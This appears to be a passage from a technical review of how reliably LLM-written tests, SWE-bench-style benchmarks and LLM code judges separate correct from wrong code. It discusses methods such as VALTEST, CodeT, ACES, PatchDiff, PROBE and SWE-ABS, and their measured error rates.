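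The other columns are more informative about ordinary use. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the largest share of incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. In the formula for belief after a pass, *a* is 0.50 and *b* is at most 0.11, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 4.4. If half of the patches were correct beforehand, about 81% of those that pass would be correct. This figure is rough because the rates are averages over very different problems.

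The two studies chose and scored faults differently, which helps explain why tests rejected 88.6% of incorrect patches in one but detected only 25% of faults in the other. Konstantinou and colleagues selected the hardest fault for each task and counted it as detected only if the test that failed on the faulty program passed on a correct one. Lu and colleagues count any rejection of an incorrect patch, even one made for a bad reason. Their data suggest that some rejections come from overly strict tests. From the easiest to the hardest of their three sources of problems, GPT-5.6-sol's tests went from rejecting 82.6% of incorrect patches to rejecting 96.8%, but from accepting 79.2% of correct patches to accepting 34.3%.

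One of their examples concerns Caddy, a web server that couldn't start if its default_bind setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote tests that failed on the unpatched code and passed on the reference patch. The tests also required an error if the setting was empty, which the problem report never asked for, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept. They ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. The problem report doesn't mention the order, and the only evidence that it matters is a test the model couldn't see, so some of the measured errors may be faults in the official tests.

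Better training data helps somewhat. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test writing, which they chose by how well the resulting tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of problems on which the model got everything right rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and it also became better at repairing code.

### Filtering out wrong tests

Removing generated tests with wrong expected results before use would help. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes VALTEST, a tool that does this without running the program, based on how uncertain the model was as it wrote each number in the test.

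A model assigns a probability to each token it could write next. VALTEST takes the five most likely tokens and computes the entropy of their probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 if the model is evenly split between two tokens, and about 0.08 if it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%. VALTEST summarises the entropies of the test's inputs and of its expected result, and passes the summaries to a classifier. The classifier learns from tests that were labelled by running them on correct solutions.

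In the paper's example, GPT-4o wrote four tests for a function that finds the largest amount of water two vertical lines can hold. Two tests had the right expected result, with entropies of 0.1 and 0 for that result. In the other two, the expected result was 8 instead of 20 (entropy 1.3) and 18 instead of 25 (entropy 2). Across several models and benchmarks, filtering raised the share of valid tests by up to 29%, and an agent that used the filtered tests wrote more correct programs.

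The entropy filter works for errors the model is unsure about, such as a calculation that is too hard for it, but it can miss confident misreadings. A model that has wrongly settled on counting from 1 can write the expected result 1 with an entropy close to zero, and the filter will probably keep the test.

### Choosing among programs

Another approach keeps the doubtful tests and uses them only to rank programs. The model writes many programs and many tests for the same request, and a tool runs every program on every test. CodeT, which Bei Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) expresses each group's score as the share of all programs that are in the group multiplied by the share of tests they pass. A program therefore ranks highly if it passes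 many tests and many other programs pass the same ones.

Here is a small example based on the list task. Programs A and B count from 0 and are correct. Program C counts from 1. Program D also counts from 1 and forgets to check that the values are odd. Program E adds up all the odd values, whatever their position. The model has written five tests, and in tests 4 and 5 it counted from 1 when working out the expected result:

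| Test | Input | Expected | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | [4, 3] | 0 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 3 | [3, 4, 4, 3] | 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 4 | [5, 3] | 3 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| 5 | [2, 3, 4, 6] | 3 | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |

A, B and C tie on the number of tests passed, with three each. CodeT ranks A and B above C because they form a group of two, which scores 2/5 × 3/5 = 0.24, while C is in a group by itself and scores 1/5 × 3/5 = 0.12.

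Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, weight the tests instead. What matters for ranking is a test's discriminative power, δ, which is the chance that a correct program passes it minus the chance that a wrong program does. Nobody can compute δ without knowing which programs are correct. ACES estimates it from how well each test agrees with the others:

1. Leave the test out and count how many of the other tests each program passes.
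2. Pair every program that passes the left-out test with every program that fails it.
3. Compute the share of pairs in which the program that passes has the higher count, with ties counting half. This is an AUROC, with the left-out test playing the role of the correct answer.
4. Subtract 0.5 and multiply by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of programs that pass the test. If the result is negative, set it to zero. This is the test's weight.

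Without test 1, A and B pass two tests each, C passes three, and D and E pass one each. A and B beat D and E but lose to C, so the program that passes test 1 wins four of the six pairs. The weight is (0.67 − 0.5) × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.04. Test 2 gets the same weight. Without test 3, A, B and C pass two tests each, and D and E pass one each. The program that passes test 3 wins every pair, so the weight is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Without test 4, A and B pass three tests each, C passes two, E passes one and D passes none. C and D, which pass test 4, win only one of the six pairs, so its weight is zero. Test 5 also gets zero weight, so ACES discards both wrong tests without any labels showing which tests are wrong. Each program's score is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes, which is 0.20 for A and B, 0.12 for C, and zero for D and E.

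The method rests on an identity that Sun and colleagues prove:

expected AUROC − ½ = [π(1 − π) / *p*(1 − *p*)] × (*r* − ½) × δ

Here π is the share of programs that are correct, and *r* is the AUROC with which the other tests rank correct programs above wrong ones. Multiplying by *p*(1 − *p*) cancels the denominator. When there are many tests, *r* hardly depends on which one is left out, so the weight is proportional to δ as long as *r* is above ½. If *r* is below ½, the sign flips and the method gives more weight to misleading tests.

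On HumanEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 200 programs and 500 tests per task. A randomly chosen program was correct 68.4% of the time, CodeT's choice 78.1%, and the program that passed the most tests 80.5%. The simple version of ACES reached 82.9%, and a version that repeatedly updates the weights reached 84.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B are now very old, so their scores are of historical interest only, but the DeepSeek results show that choosing programs by generated tests can be worse than choosing at random. On a set of LeetCode problems, a random DeepSeek program was correct 20.7% of the time, and the one that passed the most generated tests only 17.1%. ACES's simple version reached 25.0%.

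### When tests share a mistake

The identity assumes that once we know whether a program is correct, its result on one test gives no information about its result on another. The simple version of ACES also needs the average δ to exceed zero by a margin, about 0.07 for 500 tests.

When tests err independently, a large number of them can identify a correct program reliably. With 500 tests, an average δ of 0.2 and 100 wrong programs, Sun and colleagues' bound implies that ranking programs by how many tests they pass puts a correct program first more than 99% of the time. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but errors that come from one misreading of the request don't, so 300 tests that all wrongly count from 1 provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than 300.

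This can go wrong if the model misreads the request slightly more often. Suppose B is replaced with a second program that counts from 1, and the expected result of test 2 changes from 0 to 3. The two programs that count from 1 now pass four tests each, and A, the only correct program, passes two. ACES gives no weight to tests 1 and 2 and 0.04 to each of the others, so the two programs that count from 1 score 0.12 and A scores 0.04. CodeT also chooses the programs that count from 1. Test 1 is the only test that A passes and all the wrong programs fail, but ACES gives it no weight because it disagrees with the other tests.

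The average δ was high enough in only 71% of the MBPP tasks for which GPT-3.5-Turbo had written both correct and incorrect programs. It was zero or negative in 52 tasks, where the simple version of ACES chose a correct program 9 times and the more elaborate version 16 times. The table of passes and failures doesn't show whether the average δ is high enough for a given task. If every program is wrong, these methods still rank one of them first.

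Menet and colleagues explain why running more tests doesn't fix a misreading. They consider an agent that writes a program and tests, runs them, reads the results and tries again. Its reward has a part it can observe, which is whether its program passes its own tests, and a hidden part, which is whether those tests match what the user wanted. Under their assumptions, the average loss per round over *T* rounds, compared with the best possible solution, is at most:

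β√(Γ/*T*) + Δ

The first term covers what the agent can learn by running code, such as how a software library behaves, and it shrinks as *T* grows. Γ measures the uncertainty about this, and β depends on the number of possible solutions. Δ is the loss from ambiguity in the request, and it stays the same however many rounds the agent runs.

The estimate of Δ is the difference between a model's success rate when given the benchmark's hidden tests and its success rate when using tests it wrote itself. For Qwen3-235B after ten rounds, the gap was about 31 percentage points on the hardest BigCodeBench tasks and 16 on quantum programming tasks. It was close to zero on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. A different model, MiniMax-M2.7, had a gap of about 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problem reports.

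At least part of the gap must come from how well each model writes tests, rather than from ambiguity, because the gap varied between models given the same request. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 improved a great deal when they had the hidden tests but hardly at all with their own, even on the LeetCode problems where Qwen3-235B had almost no gap.

Still, more information about the intent helps. When Menet and colleagues added a description of the hidden tests, with sample inputs and outputs, to the quantum programming tasks, Qwen3-235B's improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. For the list task, one sample such as "[5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12" would rule out counting from 1, if the model checks its tests against it.

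## How often is code that passes its tests still wrong?

Both generated tests and the tests that programmers write for their own projects miss many faults. The best evidence about programmers' tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, because several research groups have looked for errors in patches that passed its tests. They rejected between 8% and 32% of these patches, depending on how they searched and what they counted as an error.

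### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts with an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature in one of 12 Python projects. A developer has already fixed the issue with what is called the reference patch. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

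Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems. OpenAI produced it in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 of the original problems and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

It matters that the tests are hidden. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote patches and could revise them using generated tests. Before the revisions, 229 patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden ones. Afterward, 251 passed the generated tests, and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The revisions therefore raised the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 22, but they also raised the number of those that failed the hidden tests by 14.

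Hidden tests can also miss errors, because the developer who fixed the issue wrote them to check one particular fix. The grader runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix, so it skips many of the project's existing tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the test files on 877 passing patches from three coding agents, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One of the failing patches changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data in an older format. It failed a test of the matching decoding function, which apparently couldn't read the new output.

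Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that no developer had tested for. It uses differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. PatchDiff gives GPT-4o-mini the agent's patch and the reference patch, and prompts it to write a test that only one of them passes. It then runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests that fail at random. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

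### A patch that fixes only the visible symptom

Django issue 11276 shows how a wrong patch can pass its tests. Django's `escape()` function makes text safe to display on a web page by replacing certain characters with codes. The requested change would make the code for an apostrophe `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Browsers display both as an apostrophe, so the change looks harmless.

Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links. If the text has already been through `escape()`, `urlize()` must first convert the codes back into characters, and the old version recognised only the old code for the apostrophe. The reference patch updated both functions, but Trae, a coding agent, updated only `escape()`. With Trae's patch, `escape()` replaces an apostrophe in an address with the new code, `urlize()` doesn't convert it back, and the link points to the wrong address. The patch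 passed because the developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, use this example to introduce PROBE, a tool that looks for such gaps without needing a wrong patch from an agent. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the reference patch. Some changes follow fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with "false", and others are plausible mistakes written by GPT-5-mini.
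2. Keep the altered patches that pass all the benchmark's tests. For issue 11276, one of these had a changed `urlize()`, which showed that no test checked that part of the fix.
3. Ask the model for a test that the reference patch passes and the altered patch fails. Here, the test runs `escape()` and `urlize()` one after the other and checks the final address, so Trae's patch fails it.
4. Discard tests that depend on how the reference patch happens to be written. For example, a test shouldn't fail because a variable has a different name.

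For 385 of the 500 issues (77%), at least one altered patch passed every test. This shows how much room the tests leave for mistakes, not how often agents submit such patches, because GPT-5-mini could read the tests and was trying to get past them. A few altered patches may also have behaved exactly like the reference.

Li and colleagues also ran the new tests on patches from ten leading agents. The new tests rejected 329 of about 3,850 patches that had passed the original tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Two of the researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches and judged them invalid, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case. For most of the 66, the original tests' inputs couldn't expose the error. For one issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, every original input gave the same result whether the program rounded a number or cut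 off its decimals.

An older tool, UTBoost, uses a model to write extra tests from the issue and the code. Li and colleagues ran it on the same patches, and it rejected 129. Only 14 patches were rejected by both tools, and two random selections of the same sizes would share about 11. Either the tools find very different faults or some of their rejections are mistaken. In both cases, passing one audit is weak evidence that a patch would pass another.

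Wrong verdicts can also come from the software that reads the test logs. UTBoost reports errors in the software SWE-bench uses for this. According to Wu and colleagues, correcting them changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified without any new tests.

### How far scores fall under stronger tests

Researchers found the same weakness in earlier benchmarks. In 2023, EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, using the benchmark's own solutions to work out the expected results. According to Li and colleagues, the added tests lowered pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP by 15% to 20%.

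*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code around the reference patch that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, along with tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 agents that had passed the original tests, and the average score fell by 14.6 points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, so weak tests can distort the ranking of agents as well as their scores.

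Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and found that 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. The average score fell by 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, so the harder tasks didn't have better tests.

How far a score falls depends heavily on who writes the new tests. For the five agents in both studies' published results, scores fell by an average of 7.0 points under PROBE's tests and 14.4 points under SWE-ABS's.

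Before testing whether formal specifications help, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) audited a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 issues. For each passing patch, a language model tried to write a test that Claude's patch failed and the reference patch passed. On 58.2% of the 500 issues, Claude's patch passed the hidden tests and the search found no such test.

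The 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 issues, or 134 patches. Claude had passed only 425 issues, so the audit overturned about 32% of its passing patches. The paper incorrectly gives this share as 26.8%, or "a quarter".

The table compares the audits by the share of passing patches they rejected:

| Audit | Patches from | Passing patches | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 3 older agents | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
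| PatchDiff | the same 3 agents | 877 | 260 (29.6%) |
| PROBE | 10 agents | about 3,850 | 329 (8.5%) |
| SWE-ABS | 30 agents | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| SWE-Proof | Claude Opus 4.8 | 425 | 134 (31.5%) |

### Is every difference from the reference an error?

The two highest figures include every patch that behaves differently from the reference on some input. But the reference is only one developer's solution, and it may do things the issue doesn't require. If the issue doesn't cover an input, two different results can both be acceptable.

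The reference can even contradict the request. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed et al., 2026) gives an example from jansson, a JSON library. The description of a new function specified that it should return 0 if its input wasn't a JSON object. Three language models wrote code to do this, but the developer's version returned −1. The models' code didn't compile for other reasons, but if it had, a comparison with the reference would have counted the 0 as a mistake.

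To find out how often a difference was an error, Wang and colleagues manually examined 77 of the 260 patches that PatchDiff had flagged. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy doesn't allow points with imaginary coordinates, but when a setting called `evaluate` was off, it also rejected points with ordinary coordinates. The agent's patch fixed this by skipping the coordinate check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy accepted imaginary coordinates too. Half of the 22 wrong patches similarly resolved the issue but broke something else.

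If the 77 patches are typical, these results suggest that roughly 11% to 31% of all 877 passing patches are wrong. The lower figure, which matches Wang and colleagues' own estimate, assumes that every undecided patch is right. In that case about 74 of the 260 flagged patches are wrong, and adding the 23 that failed the developers' tests without being flagged by PatchDiff gives about 97. The upper figure assumes that every undecided patch is wrong. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both PatchDiff and the developers' tests missed.

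If the same proportions held for SWE-Proof, about 38 of its 134 overturned patches would be clearly wrong, or 9% of the patches that passed. Most of the other overturned patches would be in doubt. The proportions could easily be different, since SWE-Proof's patches came from a much newer model and its audit worked differently.

SWE-ABS has doubtful cases too. Django issue 10973 asked for a change in how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database's command-line program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. SWE-ABS counts 25 patches as wrong because they leave out this conversion and fail if the password is stored as a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the patches are wrong only if a number is an allowed input.

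Yu and colleagues also inspected the new tests for all 500 issues and found that the tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 issues entirely reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average drop in score from 14.6 points to 11.2.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that about one in ten passing patches in these studies is wrong. The true share could be two or three times as high, but to find out, someone would have to decide what each issue required.

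The projects' maintainers, who review proposed changes, are best placed to judge a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. This isn't a rate of wrong code, because a maintainer can turn down a patch that works but is badly written. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

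### Tests that reject correct code

Correct code can also fail hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 issues from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each issue. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 82 of the issues (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct patch didn't need. One issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The developer wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails before any test of its behaviour can run.

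In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one SymPy change fixed three issues. The benchmark describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

OpenAI chose issues that a model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other issues are fine, the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed.

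In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same, partly because models had seen the benchmark's issues or solutions during training (contamination). GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some issues or reference patches from memory.

Contamination can also hide unfair tests. The tests for one Django issue require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue's description doesn't explicitly request. While working on the issue, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that remembers such a detail can pass tests that an equally good programmer without that knowledge would fail.

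OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose insufficient testing as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

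### What faulty labels do to other measurements

Most studies of other checks, such as model judges and probes, take their labels from tests, which can pass wrong code and fail correct code. These errors can greatly distort a check's measured accuracy. Suppose that 400 of 500 patches pass the hidden tests, but 40 of those are wrong, and that 20 of the 100 that fail are correct. Measured against the tests, a check that made the same 60 mistakes would get a perfect score. A check that judged every patch correctly would reject the 40 and accept the 20, giving it a false rejection rate of 10%, a false acceptance rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.85.

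As models improve and fewer patches fail, correct patches that unfair tests rejected can make up a larger share of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 75 of the 500 issues, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed.

Comparing two checks on the same test-based labels avoids some of the problem, but only if both are equally likely to repeat the tests' mistakes. A probe trained on such labels may well repeat those mistakes, because it learns to predict whether code will pass the tests rather than whether the code is correct.

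## Can a language model tell by reading whether code is right?

To judge code correctly without running it, a model judge has to do three things:

1. Work out from the request what a correct program would return.
2. Follow the code to work out what this program returns.
3. Look for an allowed input on which the two differ.

To accept a program, the judge has to establish that no input makes it fail. Reading has an advantage over testing here, because a line of code applies to every input that reaches it. A reader can see that something is wrong with "if n is 1,000,000, return 0", while a test would reveal the problem only if it used that exact number.

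Code is hard to follow when the meaning of a line depends on something elsewhere. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, where two patches tried to fix how it shortens years before 1000 to two digits. For the year 476, both seem to return 76. One of them calls `format(476, "04d")`, which in ordinary Python gives 0476, and keeps the last two digits. With a simple prompt, the judge concluded that the patches were equivalent. But the Django file defines its own `format` function, which takes a date instead of a number, so the patch that calls it crashes. A more demanding prompt made the judge look up the definition, and it found the problem.

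### Ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest judge answers yes or no. Others explain a rejection and propose a fix, choose between two programs, give a score, or search the whole repository before they decide.

Comparing two programs helps the judge, because the fault often lies where they differ. But the judge's choice doesn't show that either program is right, since a judge that has to choose will pick one even if both are wrong.

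When a language model scores programs one at a time, it often gives a correct program and a wrong one the same score. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, had ten models separately score a correct and a wrong program for the same task on a scale from 1 to 5. The two scores were equal in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the model.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoid ties by using the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues compute the average instead:

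score = Σ *p*(*v*) × *v*

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of the score *v*. Suppose a judge gives one program a 5 with probability 55% and a 4 with 45%, and gives another a 5 with probability 90% and a 4 with 10%. An ordinary judge reports 5 for both, but the averages are 4.55 and 4.9. The full method uses 20 levels, runs the judge several times, and averages over three criteria: whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

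In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. The judge compared a correct attempt with a wrong one 100 times. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, the correct attempt scored higher 12 times and the two tied 88 times. With an average over the same five levels, the correct attempt scored higher 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23. Averaging produced many more right choices, but also some wrong ones, which the ordinary scores had not. Running the judge more often reduces random variation in the score but doesn't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

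### Short programs

Early in 2026, judges seemed bad at recognising correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of 40 short algorithms), and each task had a correct and a faulty program. The judges were given no tests. One prompt called for only a verdict, another for a verdict and an explanation, and a third for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

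GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. Its false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to zero. With the same change, its false rejection rate on MBPP rose from 36% to 88%.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 mistaken rejections by the reason the judge gave. In 48% of them, the judge claimed the logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would show it. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as using < instead of ≤, and in 12% it misread the request. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

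In November 2026, Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag also checked the labels, which turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives average rates:

| Judges | Labels | Prompt | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
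| Jin and Chen's five | Original | Verdict only | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| | | Explain and fix | 60.7% | 7.9% |
| Farrag's six | Original | Verdict only | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| | | Explain and fix | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| Farrag's six | Audited with stronger tests | Verdict only | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| | | Explain and fix | 16.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag's six | Also checked against the request | Verdict only | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| | | Explain and fix | 5.9% | 0.8% |

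With the same labels, the newer judges rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones. Some of this difference may come from different settings, since Farrag didn't rerun the older models. The rate fell much further with corrected labels, but the last four rows also include Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, so not all of the change comes from the labels.

### How a label audit changed the result

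The released code for checking the MBPP programs defined a function with three assertions for each task but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag called the function, all of the faulty programs failed, but so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones.

The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a judge several times. Of the 528 distinct faulty programs, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation. The judges were instructed to ignore indentation, and 28 of these programs were apparently correct apart from it, so a judge that followed the instructions and accepted them would have been marked wrong.

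Farrag ran the programs on the strongest public tests available and removed those whose labels the tests contradicted or couldn't confirm. This left 424 correct and 612 faulty programs. But a test suite can share a fault with the program it checks. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For the input 5, the task's example gives 4, but 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. The reference program makes similar mistakes, and it passed Farrag's check.

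To find more such cases, Farrag searched for inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs, mainly those that a judge had rejected. Of the 424 programs, 79 failed on an allowed input, almost a fifth. Many were Java translations in which a number became too large for its type or the code mishandled a negative remainder, like the Java program for the list task that skips negative odd numbers. In one round of this search, Farrag found 39 new defects, 29 of which a judge had already identified when rejecting the program. The benchmark had counted these correct rejections as judging errors.

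The corrected rates may be slightly too favourable to the judges, because Farrag searched less thoroughly for defects in programs that every judge had accepted. Any defect found there would turn a correct acceptance into a wrong one. The rates also depend on whether a program that fails only at a numeric limit counts as wrong. If it counts as correct, the false rejection rate is 5.0% for verdicts alone and 8.7% for verdicts with an explanation and fix.

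The judge still performs well. It rejects 3.7% of correct programs and accepts 1.0% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 96. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, the judge flags about 10 wrong ones and 3 correct ones, so about one flag in four is a false alarm. With the explain-and-fix prompt, about one flag in three is a false alarm.

In return for the extra false alarms, the developer gets an explanation of the fault and a proposed fix. When the judges rejected a faulty program, their explanation identified the fault 99.5% of the time, according to another model that checked it. The proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the tasks with the strongest tests. Applying a fix to a correct program is riskier. Of the fixes proposed for programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, 29% failed the tests or didn't run.

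Judges also differ greatly in how often they reject correct code. On the audited labels, going by verdicts alone, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash only 1.9%. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Farrag describes a similar pattern in RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 study of short hardware designs. Its twelve judges rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, but eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

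### Patches in real projects

Ugare and Chandra's judge is an agent that can search a project and open any of its files, but can't run its code. It receives two patches for the same issue and predicts whether they would give the same results on the project's tests. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with a template in which the agent must state what each patch changes and trace what every relevant test would do with each patch before drawing a conclusion.

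On 170 pairs that the researchers chose for their difficulty, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. It also raised the number of steps from 10 to 28. Even with the template, the agent judged 17% of the pairs with different test results to be equivalent.

A further experiment used 200 patches by another coding agent, half of them correct according to the tests. Here the judge compared each patch with the reference patch:

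| What the judge did | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explored the project, ordinary prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explored the project, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The agent that reached 93% could see the reference patch, which is a correct solution, and the code of the tests that would decide the label, so it was predicting the results of known tests. That is useful to someone who has the tests and wants to avoid running them, for example when training a coding model. But a person who has just asked an agent for a new feature has neither the tests nor a reference patch. Even a program that only measured the textual similarity of the two patches reached 73%, although the researchers chose its cutoff on the same patches.

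Kwok and colleagues' judge works without a reference patch, but it has the easier task of choosing the best of several attempts. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, it compared attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, resolved 76.8% of the 500 issues on its own. The judge's choices resolved 78.2%, a gain of 7 issues. A perfect judge would have gained 38, because at least one of the three attempts was right for 84.4% of the issues.

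This judge read everything the coding agent had done, including the output of its commands, which may have included the results of tests the agent ran. It was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and now dated model, and a stronger one might choose better. The judge helped more on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Choosing among five attempts by one model, it raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%.

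Results are much worse when a model gives a plain verdict on a single patch. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found median false acceptance rates of 40% to 66% for three judges that saw only the repository's name, the issue and the patch.

### Why do judges miss wrong patches?

Current judges accept about 1% of faulty short programs but around half of wrong patches. The studies behind these figures differ in fault type, project size, label reliability and what the judge could see.

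Most of the faults in Farrag's programs were planted, and a planted fault tends to look out of place in an otherwise correct program. When a model writes the code, a mistake is more likely to be a plausible misreading of the task that affects the whole program, and the judge may misread the task in the same way.

CodeJudgeBench partly tests this, because its programs are short and contain models' own mistakes. Jiang and colleagues collected programs that Claude, Gemini and Qwen models wrote for programming-contest problems, and paired programs that passed the tests with programs that failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 26 judges, chose the correct program in 82.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It was almost perfect on JudgeBench, an older benchmark with simpler problems and wrong answers from weaker models. So judges can miss many faults in short programs too, when the problems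 are hard and a capable model wrote the programs. Current judges would probably do better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model.

*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to score a program on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. One was an ordinary model judge. The other was the program's log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the program's tokens, given the task. The judges, especially the larger ones, did well on programs that models had written but failed to distinguish correct programs from mutants with a minimal change. Log-probabilities did worse on the model-written programs but consistently scored the correct program above its mutant.

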